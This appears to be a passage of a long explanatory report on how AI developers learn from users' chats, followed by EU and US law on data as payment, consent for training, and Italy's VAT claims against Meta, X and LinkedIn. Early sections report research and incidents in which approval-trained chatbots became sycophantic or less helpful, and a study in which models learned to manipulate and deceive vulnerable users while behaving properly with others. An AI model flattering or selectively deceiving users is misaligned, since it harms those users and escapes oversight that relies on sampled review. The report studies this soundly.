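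Meta tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot for approval (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users of Meta AI can leave a heart-shaped "love" reaction on a reply, though only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three chatbots, varying only the weight given to its score. They tested each chatbot on at least a million prompts from real users.

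A small weight raised love reactions by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%, while a larger weight raised reactions by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said "bye" more often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. "Bye" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's replies and 2.8% of the most heavily trained model's, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing.

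Users' thumbs ratings played a similar part in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that its changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up even if it later leads them to make a bad decision.

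*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the model was slightly off before release, but OpenAI launched it because it had done well in A/B tests. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, so it was checking the model partly against the same kind of signal it had trained on. A model that had learned to please raters would probably have passed. The update combined several changes, so this episode does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Meta's experiment is better evidence that training on approval can change a model's manner and make it less helpful.

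Training on approval can also produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

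### Paid experts, synthetic data and automatic checks

Developers can often get a training signal without their users by paying people to compare replies. Meta still relied mainly on such annotators for its character chatbots. Nie and colleagues explain that users' signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas Meta could control what its annotators compared. The team used only two user signals, whether someone continued the conversation and whether they left a thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples. Han and colleagues argue against relying on annotators, because annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want.

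Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on WildChat feedback, without any pairs compared by human annotators, and tested it against models trained on such pairs. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a general test, while the best rival scored 95.1%. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, it scored 69.7% against the best rival's 62.8%. The comparison is rough, and the model was built on a newer base model than its rivals, which may account for some of its success. Even so, the model trained on free feedback came close to those trained on paid comparisons on most of the tests and beat them on some.

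Another substitute is synthetic data, which a model generates. Liu and colleagues trained on answers from GPT-4o-mini, and its answers to randomly chosen requests, whether or not anyone had complained, gave the best results on WildBench. Developers can also simulate the users. Jin and colleagues had simulated users point out the mistakes in 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems, without correcting them. Training on these exchanges raised a model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, people had already marked the errors in those solutions, so the simulation also relied on human work.

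Developers can often check answers to programming and mathematics problems automatically. Whether a program passes its tests is a clearer signal than a user's reaction. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes how GitHub trained its coding assistant with an automatic grader, which let it use unlabelled code samples. Cursor also trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, even though it gets a lot of feedback from users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that model's improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods.

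### What only users can supply

Automatic checks work only if the developer knows what to check. Cursor says that benchmarks measure communication style poorly, and that the person is the hardest part of a coding session to simulate. A program can pass every test and still be deleted because it annoys the programmer who asked for it. Users' reactions provide evidence of failures the developer did not think to test for.

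Models are also worse at judging errors they can't fix themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a large model choose between a corrected reply and an uncorrected one. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72% when it had needed a user's comment. As models improve, they will probably learn less from a typical comment, because they will already have caught most of the errors. The comments that remain useful will be about errors that models tend to miss when reviewing their own work.

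Users also show developers what people want from a model and how often they want it. A paid writer could invent a request for a letter about a boiler, but she would not know how many people ask for one, or how badly they describe the problem. Having more users also helps when the amount of data stays about the same. Jin and colleagues trained one model on data from 1,268 users and another on a similar amount of data from only 10, and the first model was better. Peng and colleagues found the same for reward models when they increased the number of users tenfold and kept the amount of data constant. A new user's first few conversations may therefore be worth more to a developer than the same number from someone who has already supplied thousands.

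A few exchanges may still be valuable when the aim is to suit one person. In another experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model learned from a single simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, an AI judge with that user's tastes preferred the new model's replies more than 85% of the time. The same exchanges would be a poor guide to what everyone else wants.

Reactions lose value faster than requests do. A complaint about a reply from GPT-3.5 concerns mistakes that a newer model may no longer make, but developers can still use the original request to train or test any later model. Cursor's training method for Tab needs reactions to the current version of the model, so the company releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

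## What do consumer and data protection law say about paying with data?

If developers gain even modestly from chats, users are giving them something useful. The EU's top court is now considering whether a company that takes data from its users may still call its service free.

In February 2015, Facebook's German sign-up page displayed the slogan "Facebook ist und bleibt kostenlos" ("Facebook is and remains free"). Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the German federation of consumer organisations, sued, arguing that users paid with their data. The Berlin Regional Court rejected this argument because it did not regard intangible consideration as a cost (vzbv, *Facebook in breach of German data protection law*, 2018). The appeal court also held that a service is free if it costs the consumer no money. The federation appealed again, and Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof,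 referred the question to the Court of Justice as Case C-643/25 (Westphal, *EU's top court to consider German case concerning Meta advertising for Facebook*, 2025).

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are banned in all circumstances. Point 20 of the list bans companies from describing a product as free if the consumer has to pay anything beyond the unavoidable cost of responding to the offer and collecting the product. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, proposed that personal data can count as payment under this rule when a consumer discloses it and consents to its commercial use.

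Medina's first difficulty was the wording. Some language versions of point 20 refer to money, while others could cover anything of economic value. In passages that Wery (2026), in *Un réseau social n'est pas « gratuit » si l'utilisateur paye avec ses données*, quotes, she concludes that the text alone cannot settle the matter. She relied instead on *Peek & Cloppenburg*, a case about a magazine promotion for which a clothing retailer had supplied pictures. The Court accepted there that payment need not be in money, provided that it has economic value and a definite link to what the other side does in return. (That link resembles the direct link in VAT law, but VAT has its own test.)

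Medina found that users' data meets both conditions, because it brings in advertising revenue that pays for the service. Users keep their data, but she did not think this mattered. She also pointed out that users may not know what their data is worth, and that later EU laws recognise contracts in which consumers supply data instead of money.

Her proposal has an exception for data that a company processes exclusively to provide the service or to meet its legal duties. A company can call its weather app free if it uses a person's location only to show the local forecast, but not if it also uses the location to sell advertising and requires users to agree to this.

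Meta objected that the list of banned practices is exhaustive, that data protection law already governs the subject, and that the proposal would restrict its freedom to do business. Medina replied that an exhaustive list can still contain broad terms, that consumer and data protection law apply together, and that Meta may keep exchanging its service for data as long as it doesn't call the service free. Her opinion does not bind the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, who had not given judgment by early December 2026.

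In *If "free" means free of data (C-643/25)*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) counted 199 binding rules in EU digital law that require someone to supply something free of charge, and found that 93% of them mention only money. If the same reading applied to all of them, so that data counted as a cost, 107 duties on private firms would change. For instance, a firm that has to provide a free complaints procedure could no longer make people agree to marketing before using it.

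Medina did not propose this. Her answer concerns what companies may claim in advertising, and a court could accept it without changing every duty to supply something free. Schrepel also found a rule on crypto-assets under which an offer is not free if buyers must provide personal data. The rule on the word "free" does not mention data, but this proves little because lawmakers wrote it in 2005, when Facebook was a year old. That weakens an argument Meta's defenders could make from the crypto-asset rule, that lawmakers say so when they want data to count.

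### What users can demand in return

Medina cites *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), often called the Digital Content Directive. Since January 2022 it has given consumers rights against a company when a digital service is faulty, whether they pay money or provide personal data. It has almost the same exception for data that a company uses only to supply the service or obey the law.

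Subscribers and users who give only data have slightly different rights. Suppose a fault in a chatbot deletes some saved conversations. Any user covered by the directive can ask the company to fix the problem without charge. If the company fails to do so, a subscriber can demand a lower price, or cancel if the fault is more than minor. A user who gave only data has no price to reduce, but can cancel even over a minor fault.

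The directive defines a price as money or a digital representation of value, such as a voucher. Personal data is therefore not a price, although providing it gives the user many of a paying customer's rights. National law still decides whether the user has made a valid contract, and data protection law prevails where it conflicts with the directive.

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, had already acted against Facebook's slogan. In a 2018 decision, published in its *Bollettino Settimanale* (2018), it found that Facebook had misled people by stressing that the service was free without properly explaining how it would profit from their data. AGCM imposed two fines of €5 million each. A court in Rome upheld the fine for the slogan and annulled the other, which concerned data sharing with third parties.

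Facebook appealed to Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2021). It argued that personal data is the subject of a fundamental right and so cannot be bought or sold, which would mean that users had paid nothing. The court rejected the appeal in judgment 2631/2021, holding that Facebook was making money from the data whether or not anyone called it a commodity, and that users had to know this. VATupdate's *Are social networks free?* (2023) translates the court's term for this practice as the "capitalisation of personal data", which Facebook did without users' knowledge.

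A few weeks earlier, a civil court in Bologna had gone further. According to *Sul rapporto giuridico utente/piattaforma* (Albertini, 2021), the court treated the user's data as what she gave in exchange for the service, even though Facebook said the service was free. AGCM recorded that Facebook had already replaced the slogan "it's free and always will be" with "it's quick and easy" in August 2019.

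AGCM has since applied similar reasoning in other cases. It fined Meta again in 2024, this time over what Instagram told new users about commercial use of their data. *Pratiche commerciali scorrette per illecito trattamento dei dati personali* (Rumi, 2025) compares this decision with the 2018 one. AGCM also acted against the toll company Telepass for poorly informing people seeking insurance quotes about the data it collected from them, a dispute that reached the Corte di Cassazione (2026).

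### Whether a fundamental right can be a price

The first draft of the Digital Content Directive described data as "counter-performance", a legal term that means much the same as consideration. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises the EU's institutions, objected strongly. Its *Opinion 4/2017 on the Proposal for a Directive* (2017) compared the trade in personal data to the trade in human organs. It argued that a market may exist, but the law should not endorse it. In the Supervisor's view, people cannot sell their own fundamental rights.

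The Supervisor also objected on practical grounds that someone who agrees to let a company "improve consumers' experience" has little idea what she has given up, unlike someone who pays €10. It added that the word "counter-performance" groups together very different uses of data, since a company may use data to secure a service, personalise it or sell the data on.

Lawmakers dropped the word and added a statement that personal data "cannot be considered as a commodity". A separate proposal to amend the Consumer Rights Directive also avoided the word, but the EDPS (2018) objected that its new definitions would still let consumers "pay" with their data. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint letter* (2017), in which industry groups opposed parts of the draft Digital Content Directive, had cited the EDPS's earlier concerns. The groups represented developers and publishers, who would have had new duties towards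 people who used their products without paying money.

The Weizenbaum Institute (2018), a German research centre, disagreed and urged lawmakers to keep the original wording. The best argument for doing so is that companies take the data whether or not the law recognises an exchange. If it doesn't, the company keeps the data and the user loses her remedies. One weakness in the comparison with organs is that European countries ban the sale of organs but allow websites that fund themselves with their users' data. People also already accept money for things that fundamental rights protect without being thought to sell their dignity, as when a model charges for the use of her picture.

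As Lener points out, the directive's compromise leaves it unclear what kind of contract people make when they exchange data for services, because the EU and Italy now allow the exchange but deny that data is comparable to a price. Facebook's defence in Italy is another reason for caution about the Supervisor's principle, because Facebook used a rule meant to protect users to argue for telling them less.

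The Supervisor's argument about the consequences of calling data a payment is stronger. A buyer normally cannot take her money back just because she has changed her mind, but a user can withdraw consent to the use of her data at any time. A court can respect that right and still tell a company not to advertise its service as free, which is roughly what Medina proposes.

### Is training part of the service?

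Facebook's advertising clearly falls outside Medina's exception. A chatbot without advertising is a harder case. OpenAI has to process the tenant's request to write her letter, and the exception covers that. But OpenAI may then train a later model on the same exchange, and whether it does so to provide the service is less obvious.

A developer could argue that training a later model on users' data is part of supplying the current service. Few people expect a chatbot to stay the same after they sign up, and the Digital Content Directive requires companies to supply updates that keep a service up to standard. Cursor updates its model so often that a programmer who rejects an edit in the morning may be using a model trained on that rejection by the afternoon. It is hard to separate the current service from a later model when a product changes this quickly.

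The case against applying the exception seems stronger on the directive's wording. The exception applies only if the company uses the data *exclusively* to provide the service, so any further purpose rules it out. ChatGPT writes the same letter whether or not the tenant allows training, so OpenAI does not need the training to serve her. OpenAI also sells the improved model to other people, including businesses whose data it leaves out of training by default.

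The directive also exempts free open-source software when the developer uses personal data only to improve the security, compatibility or interoperability of that specific software. Lawmakers would have had little need for this exemption if improving a product already counted as supplying it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, reasoned similarly in its 2019 guidelines on online contracts. It said that companies generally cannot justify using data to improve a service by saying that their contract with the user requires it.

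If the Court agrees with Medina, and training falls outside the exception, OpenAI might still be able to call ChatGPT free. Her proposal concerns data that consumers *have to* provide, and the tenant could have switched training off at no cost. vzbv might reply that a setting hidden in a menu doesn't give consumers a real choice. Some Gemini functions work only with Keep Activity on, and Google would find it harder to call those free.

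The Digital Content Directive has a lower threshold. It covers the tenant as soon as she provides personal data that OpenAI uses for a purpose beyond answering her, whether or not she could have refused. Oddly, if she had switched training off and OpenAI had used her data only to answer her, she might have had no remedies under the directive. Most companies probably use some account data for other purposes, such as marketing, in which case the directive would still cover her.

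### What makes consent valid

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one of the six legal bases it allows. The user must give consent freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information and by a clear action. Courts must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to data uses that the service does not need.

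That last rule is hard to reconcile with the idea of payment, because a seller normally makes the goods conditional on the price. In a lecture on the Digital Content Directive, the law professor Christiane Wendehorst (2022) said that the rule still applied to these exchanges, but that the Court of Justice had yet to settle its scope. She thought any such condition could cause problems, especially if a dominant company imposed it.

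In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that users can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data. However, they must be able to refuse uses that are not necessary for the contract and still keep the service. The company should offer users who refuse an equivalent service without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

In November 2023, Meta introduced what critics call "pay or consent". Facebook and Instagram users in Europe could accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription starting at €9.99 a month. In *Discussing the European Commission's Meta ("pay or consent") decision with Eric Seufert*, Barczentewicz connects the offer to the Digital Markets Act, which forbids very large platforms to combine personal data from separate services without consent. The European Commission had classed Facebook, Instagram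 and Meta's advertising system as separate services, so Meta needed consent to operate its business normally.

In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded in Opinion 08/2024 that large platforms will usually fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only those two choices. It advised them to consider offering a third, with no fee and less intrusive advertising, such as ads based on the page a person is reading. It also warned against turning data protection into something people have to pay for. Meta challenged the opinion in the EU's General Court and lost. MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025) reports that Meta then appealed.

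The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act. The decision covered March to November 2024, when users had to either pay or consent to personalised advertising. Meta then introduced a free version with less personalised advertising, and later agreed to present the options differently from January 2026. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) tested that version and found some improvements, but concluded that it still fell short.

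The fine does not directly affect most AI services, because the Digital Markets Act binds only platforms that the Commission designates. The GDPR has no such limit. If an AI company told European consumers to pay €20 a month or let it train on their chats, it would have to show that the fee was appropriate and that people could realistically refuse. These rules may be one reason Google gives developers in Europe the paid tier's data terms without charge, though Google does not give a reason.

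Consent can also be invalid because the company has not explained enough. In a separate case about games on Facebook, the Bundesgerichtshof held in March 2025 that companies must fully inform consumers when they must agree to the use of their data to access a service. According to *Generalanwalt am EuGH* (Albrecht, 2026), another Advocate General proposed in September 2026 that people cannot validly agree to receive marketing from a company's partners without knowing who the partners are. By similar reasoning, an operator that passes chats to several AI developers might have to name them.

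The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent, and the Berlin court that allowed Facebook's slogan rejected five of the company's default settings for much the same reason. Anthropic's 2025 window, in which people allowed training by clicking "Accept" without moving a toggle, would probably fail this test, as would the default in ChatGPT. A company that trains on European users' chats by default therefore needs a legal basis other than consent.

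### Training without consent

In practice that basis is legitimate interest. A company can process personal data without the user's permission if it has a lawful interest in doing so and needs the data to serve that interest, and if the user's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. The user can object to the processing.

OpenAI's interest in a better model is easy to accept. Its need for the tenant's letter is less certain, because developers have some substitutes for users' chats, though none shows what real people ask for as well as the chats do. The last step is to weigh OpenAI's interest against the tenant's privacy. The result depends partly on whether she expected the training, how sensitive the exchange was and what OpenAI did to protect her, such as removing the landlord's name.

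The Board set out this approach in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model, but only after a case-by-case assessment. It suggested measures that could tip the balance in a company's favour, such as replacing names with codes and letting people object before training begins without having to give a reason.

The best-known court case concerned Meta's plan to train AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to block the plan. The court refused in May 2025, and the law journal GRUR-Prax (2025) summarised the ruling as allowing Meta to train on publicly accessible user data. The court's assessment was only preliminary, and it took into account that the posts were already public and that users could object.

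Its reasoning on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, drew criticism. In lecture slides, the lawyer Flemming Moos (2025) described it as standing on thin ice, although he sympathised with the aim of limiting the special rules for such data. Sensitive data is a bigger problem with chatbots than with public posts, because people tell a chatbot about illnesses, debts and divorces that they would not post on Facebook, and a company cannot easily remove every such detail. But a chatbot user deals directly with the company and can find the training setting, whereas someone who appears in a friend's Facebook photo may never learn that the setting exists.

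The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, with extra safeguards and an unconditional right to object. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets and narrow the definition of personal data. In February 2026 the Board and the Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition. The Parliament and the Council must both agree before the proposal becomes law.

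The choice of legal basis could also affect whether data counts as payment. In the English version that Schrepel quotes, Medina refers to the consumer's disclosure of data "and his or her consent" to commercial use. A company that relies on legitimate interest never asks for consent, so it could argue that its users have paid nothing. That would be a strange result, since the company gets the same data and the user has less say. The Digital Content Directive avoids the problem by applying whenever a consumer provides personal data, without making consent a condition. The Court may have to decide which approach fits the rule on the word "free".

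### What withdrawal can undo

If a company relies on consent, the user can withdraw it at any time, but this does not make earlier use unlawful. If it relies on legitimate interest, she can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In either case she can often ask it to erase her data. (Claims for damages are a separate matter.)

These rights work well on stored chats. OpenAI can delete the boiler letter from its servers and leave it out of the next training run. Removing it from a finished model is harder, because training on the letter slightly changed a great many weights, and training on other people's chats changed the same weights. Developers can retrain the model without the letter, which costs far more than one letter could justify, or use "machine unlearning" methods to try to reduce its influence. It is hard to prove that these methods have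 removed all of that influence.

Whether the law requires them to try depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, only statistical relationships between pieces of text. According to Moos, a higher regional court in Schleswig took the opposite view, that any personal data that comes out of a model must also be in it. The Board takes a position between these, treating a model as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, whether deliberately or through ordinary use. A model that has learned from thousands of similar letters how to write to a landlord may pass that test, but it fails if it can recite the tenant's address.

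The Board says authorities can order remedies as severe as deleting the model when a company has trained it unlawfully. It also accepts that if the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training does not necessarily make its later use unlawful. A company could therefore lose the data but keep most of what it gained from training on it.

The Digital Content Directive has a similar effect for content that is not personal data. When a user cancels, the company must normally stop using the content she created. It may keep using that content if it has combined it with other data and could separate it only with disproportionate effort, a description that fits trained models fairly well.

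A user can withdraw consent to the use of her data at any time, and the company may then have to keep providing the service without getting data in return. The directive leaves the effect on the contract to national law. In Germany, withdrawing consent does not end the contract. The company can end a continuing contract if it would be unreasonable to expect it to carry on, but it cannot claim compensation from the user for withdrawing.

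### The United States

American law focuses less on whether companies have a legal basis for each use of data and more on whether they keep their promises. In February 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, warned AI companies about quietly changing their terms. A company that collects data under one privacy policy and later rewrites it to allow training may be acting unfairly or deceptively, particularly if it applies the new terms to old data. Anthropic's 2025 change looks safer by this standard because the company notified users and applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats.

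The FTC has also required companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app, over allegations that the app had misled users about facial recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. This goes further than stopping future use of the photos, but the case arose from alleged deception, not from users changing their minds.

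Some states have added their own rules. Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it, which is close to the Schleswig court's view. California has also required developers of generative AI since January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models.

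California also comes closer than the EU to treating data openly as a price. A business there may pay consumers for their data, or charge less to those who share it, if they opt in. The difference in price must be reasonably related to what the data is worth to the business, so a business making such an offer has to estimate that value.

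## Is access in exchange for data subject to VAT?

Italy is claiming more than €1 billion in VAT from Meta, LinkedIn and X for accounts that cost users no money, on the basis that users pay with their data. A court can find that Facebook's users pay this way without valuing the data, but a tax authority has to value it because VAT is a percentage of the payment. The Court of Justice has never decided whether VAT applies to an exchange of data for access, so the outcome matters well beyond these three companies.

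### The Italian cases

The inquiry into Meta began at the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes against the EU's finances. In February 2023 the case passed to prosecutors in Milan, according to ANSA's *Pm Milano indaga su presunta evasione Meta per 870 milioni* (2023). Italy's financial police put the unpaid VAT at about €870 million for 2015 to 2021. Fortune (2023), citing Reuters, reported that the prosecutors had used a model to calculate €220 million for 2021 alone.

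La Milano's *Preliminary investigations concluded and notification to Meta Platforms Ireland* reported that, at the end of their investigation, prosecutors alleged that Meta's Irish company had failed to declare a taxable amount of €3,989,197,744.05 and had evaded €887,623,503.69 in VAT. At Italy's 22% rate, the tax on the undeclared amount is €877,623,503.69, exactly €10 million less, so somebody probably mistyped a digit. Espansione TV's *Meta non salda conti col Fisco su 877 milioni di evasione* (2025) used the lower figure, but most accounts use €887.6 million. Clifford Chance's *Potential Implications of the Tax and Criminal Proceedings on the "Meta case"* (2025) adds that the allegations also cover two senior people at the Irish company.

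X is in a similar position over a much smaller sum. The financial police finished an audit of the company in April 2024 and concluded that it owed €12.5 million for the years up to 2022. ANSA's *Pm indagano su Twitter-X, evasione fiscale da 12,5 milioni* (2025) reported that a Milan prosecutor had also opened a tax evasion inquiry, on the same grounds as in Meta's case.

The Italian revenue agency issued tax assessments in March 2025 claiming €887.6 million from Meta, about €140 million from LinkedIn and €12.5 million from X. Profit's *Meta, X and LinkedIn appeal unprecedented VAT claim by Italy* reports that all three companies appealed to a first-instance tax court after the deadline for responding passed in mid-July. Earlier Italian tax claims against technology companies had ended in settlements. Knobloch's *Meta, X and LinkedIn defend themselves against Italy's tax demands* cites Reuters,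 which called this the first failure to reach one.

The appeals are the latest publicly reported step in the three tax disputes. Nobody appears to have announced a ruling or a settlement by early December 2026. The criminal inquiries have no reported outcome either, although in April 2025 Espansione TV expected prosecutors to seek a trial of two directors of Meta's Irish company. Italy's tax courts have three levels, and TechRepublic's *Meta 'Strongly Disagrees' That It Owes Italy $1.03B in Taxes* reported that a full trial could take up to ten years.

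### Italy's argument

Suppose someone in Turin opens a Facebook account. The Italian tax authorities consider this a swap of her data, which they treat as intangible goods, for Meta's account. Italian law taxes each side of a swap separately, and VATupdate's *Italy Revenue Agency vs US Big Tech* (2025) reports that the authorities rely on Article 11 of the country's VAT law. The user owes no VAT because she is not a business. Meta is a business, and EU rules tax online services to consumers in the country where the consumer lives, so Italy can tax the account even though an Irish company provides it.

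The authorities then have to connect the account with the data. Granelli, in *Non sempre è gratis quello che non si paga*, describes their claim that the link between the two is direct and proportional. They support it with a technical report that connects the quality of users' data to the effectiveness of targeted advertising. The last step is to find the taxable amount, for which Italy has proposed the platform's costs. (Italy has also changed its general rule for valuing barter twice in 2026, according to *Operazioni di permuta* (2026).)

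The technical report is good evidence that the data earns Meta money, but it doesn't establish that Meta supplies its service in proportion to the data it gets. A user who gives a false birthday and posts twice a year gets much the same Facebook as one who posts every day. Italy can still win if proportionality doesn't matter, which depends on how strictly the courts apply the EU's test.

### The direct link

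In the leading case, Tolsma (1994), the Court of Justice held that a musician who played on a public highway and collected money from passers-by had not supplied a service for consideration. A supply for consideration requires a legal relationship in which the supplier and the customer each do something in return for what the other does, and the payment must be the value actually given for the service. The passers-by owed Mr Tolsma nothing and chose how much to give. There was also no necessary link between listening and paying, since some people did only one of the two. He would easily have met the test if he had played the same music in a hall and sold tickets.

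A Facebook account partly resembles both performances. Users must accept Meta's terms to get in, much as concertgoers need a ticket, but are then largely free to choose how much data they supply. *If you are not paying, you are the product* (Rama, 2026), a master's thesis at Lund University, concludes that users and platforms clearly have a legal relationship and that reciprocity is the difficult part. In *San Domenico Vetraria*, the Court treated two performances as reciprocal when neither side would have performed without the other.

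Several of the cases that Rama collects support Italy's position. In *Kennemer Golf*, the members of a golf club paid an annual subscription whether or not they played. The Court still found a direct link, because the club's service was to keep the course available. Meta's service could likewise be continuous access, in which case Italy wouldn't have to match each post a user reads with a particular piece of data. In *First National Bank of Chicago*, the Court held that technical difficulty in working out the amount does not prevent a payment from being consideration, so Meta can't win merely because nobody knows what one user's data is worth.

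The Court has been less consistent about uncertain payments. In *Baštová*, a stable owner supplied horses for races and received money only if they placed well. The Court found no direct link between supplying a horse and winning a prize. But in *Zlakov* (2025), a law firm acted for a client free of charge and could collect a fee from the losing side if the client won. The Court treated that fee as consideration. In *Stellantis* (2026), the Court repeated that a payment must not be voluntary, uncertain or difficult to quantify. The amount of data a new user will supply is uncertain, but if *Zlakov* is a guide, that matters less than whether she had to let the company use her data to get the service.

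### The VAT Committee's answer in 2018

Germany asked the EU VAT Committee about free online services years before Italy sent its assessments. The Committee's answer, in *Guidelines resulting from the 111th meeting of 30 November 2018* (2019), is narrower than many summaries of it. The Committee agreed unanimously that private users who let a company use their data are not carrying on a business, unless they use staff or equipment as a trader would. It also agreed that the company's service is not taxable, but only if the company offers it "under the same conditions to all users", regardless of how much data each user provides or how good that data is.

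The guideline left open what happens when a company varies its service according to the data it gets. It is also not binding, so Italy was free to reach its own conclusion even about uniform services.

There are good arguments against the Committee's reasoning even for uniform services. The Committee objected that users supply very different data and get the same thing in return. As Rama recounts, the tax scholar Sebastian Pfeiffer had argued in 2016 that users pay with *permission* to use their data, so that its "actual content and value become irrelevant". All users give the same permission when they accept the terms. Similarly, if a record company paid the same fee for the right to use each of ten songs, the fee would still be payment for those rights if one song became a hit and the others earned nothing. In Working Paper 958, written to prepare for the 2018 discussion, even the Commission's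 staff described the private user as "willing to pay their price" by granting permission.

Paweł Dudek, whom Rama also discusses, argues that users' real contribution is to tolerate constant tracking. This fits the VAT Directive, which lists an obligation to tolerate a situation as an example of a service. The argument suits social networks better than chatbots, whose users mostly type in the data themselves. Rama doubts that users are simply tolerating the tracking, since data protection law lets them object to it.

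Both arguments hold only if users must grant the permission, or accept the tracking, to get the service. Facebook's users in 2015 had to accept its terms before they could open an account, so Italy has a reasonable reply to the Committee. But the Court has never accepted such a broad permission as consideration. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) objects that users only passively consent to the use of their data and that the two sides rarely agree on its value.

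The Italian tax scholar Della Valle (2025), who opposes taxation, points out that a true barter would raise tax questions for users as well as platforms. This is a serious worry for income tax but less so for VAT, because a customer can pay with something she is not in business to sell. If a private motorist trades in her old car for a new one, the dealer owes VAT on the full price of the new car, including the part she paid with the old one, and she owes none on the car she gave up. In *Empire Stores*, a mail-order company gave goods to people who introduced themselves or others as potential customers, and the Court treated the introductions as consideration for the goods. That is quite close to supplying something in return for personal data, though the company offered each gift for a particular introduction.

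### Working Paper 1118

Italy put its own question to the VAT Committee in 2025. It argued that newer business models do link the level of service to the data a user provides, because users who restrict data sharing lose features. The Commission's staff responded in Working Paper 1118, dated 11 November 2025, which was on the Committee's agenda for 17 November. Summaries by VATupdate and Ashurst (*The EU VAT Committee's response to Italy on "Free" Tech services*) describe three scenarios.

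If a platform offers a free service on the same terms whatever data its users provide, the Commission's staff see no direct link and no VAT, as they did in 2018. If a user restricts what the platform can collect and gets a reduced service, a direct link may exist, depending on why the service was reduced. Someone who blocks an app from using her camera loses its photo filters because they need the camera, which doesn't show that the app was offering them in exchange for her data. If the platform could easily have left a feature on, its removal is better evidence of an exchange. Even then, the staff expect the taxable amount to be hard to determine.

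In the remaining scenario, the user pays a subscription, and the platform owes VAT on the fee as usual. The staff warn against assuming that the fee also measures the value of a non-paying user's data. A subscriber may be paying to avoid advertisements while the platform still collects the same data about her.

The summaries differ about who belongs in the first group. Ashurst describes it as users of platforms that treat everyone alike, while VATupdate includes anyone who leaves the privacy settings unchanged. Ashurst's version makes more sense. If users who share less get less, then a user who shares everything is getting the full service partly in return for sharing. Under VATupdate's version, a platform that gives away its service could owe VAT only on the users who share the least data.

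The paper probably hurts Italy's largest claim more than it helps. Alvarez & Marsal's *Data as Consideration* concludes that it weakens the general theory that data is consideration, but leaves room for a narrower debate about services that depend on data. Della Valle (2025), in *Il Comitato IVA nuovamente interpellato sul tema della rilevanza IVA*, reads it as tending to exclude free services from VAT, except possibly where a user's settings reduce the data she supplies. The claim against Meta covers 2015 to 2021, before Meta offered Europeans a paid version, so Italy can't point to a subscription price that users avoided by sharing data. It would have to show that Facebook's settings already changed the service, or persuade a court that accepting the terms was enough.

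The Commission's staff also suggested that new legislation might be the best way to settle the matter. The Committee does not seem to have settled it, since in July 2026 the newest list of guidelines on the European Commission's *VAT Committee* page still dated from 11 November 2025, six days before the meeting. National courts can refer questions to the Court of Justice, whose answer, unlike a guideline, would bind Italy. According to Ashurst, the European Public Prosecutor's Office was waiting for the Italian outcome before deciding whether to pursue similar cases in other countries.

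### Does the Advocate General's reading carry over?

Italy could cite Advocate General Medina's opinion that, under consumer law, users pay for Facebook with their data. Her focus on what the data is worth to the company fits VAT well, because consideration for VAT is also assessed from the supplier's side. A tax court would probably also agree with her that users can pay with data they keep, since a photographer who licenses a picture still keeps it.

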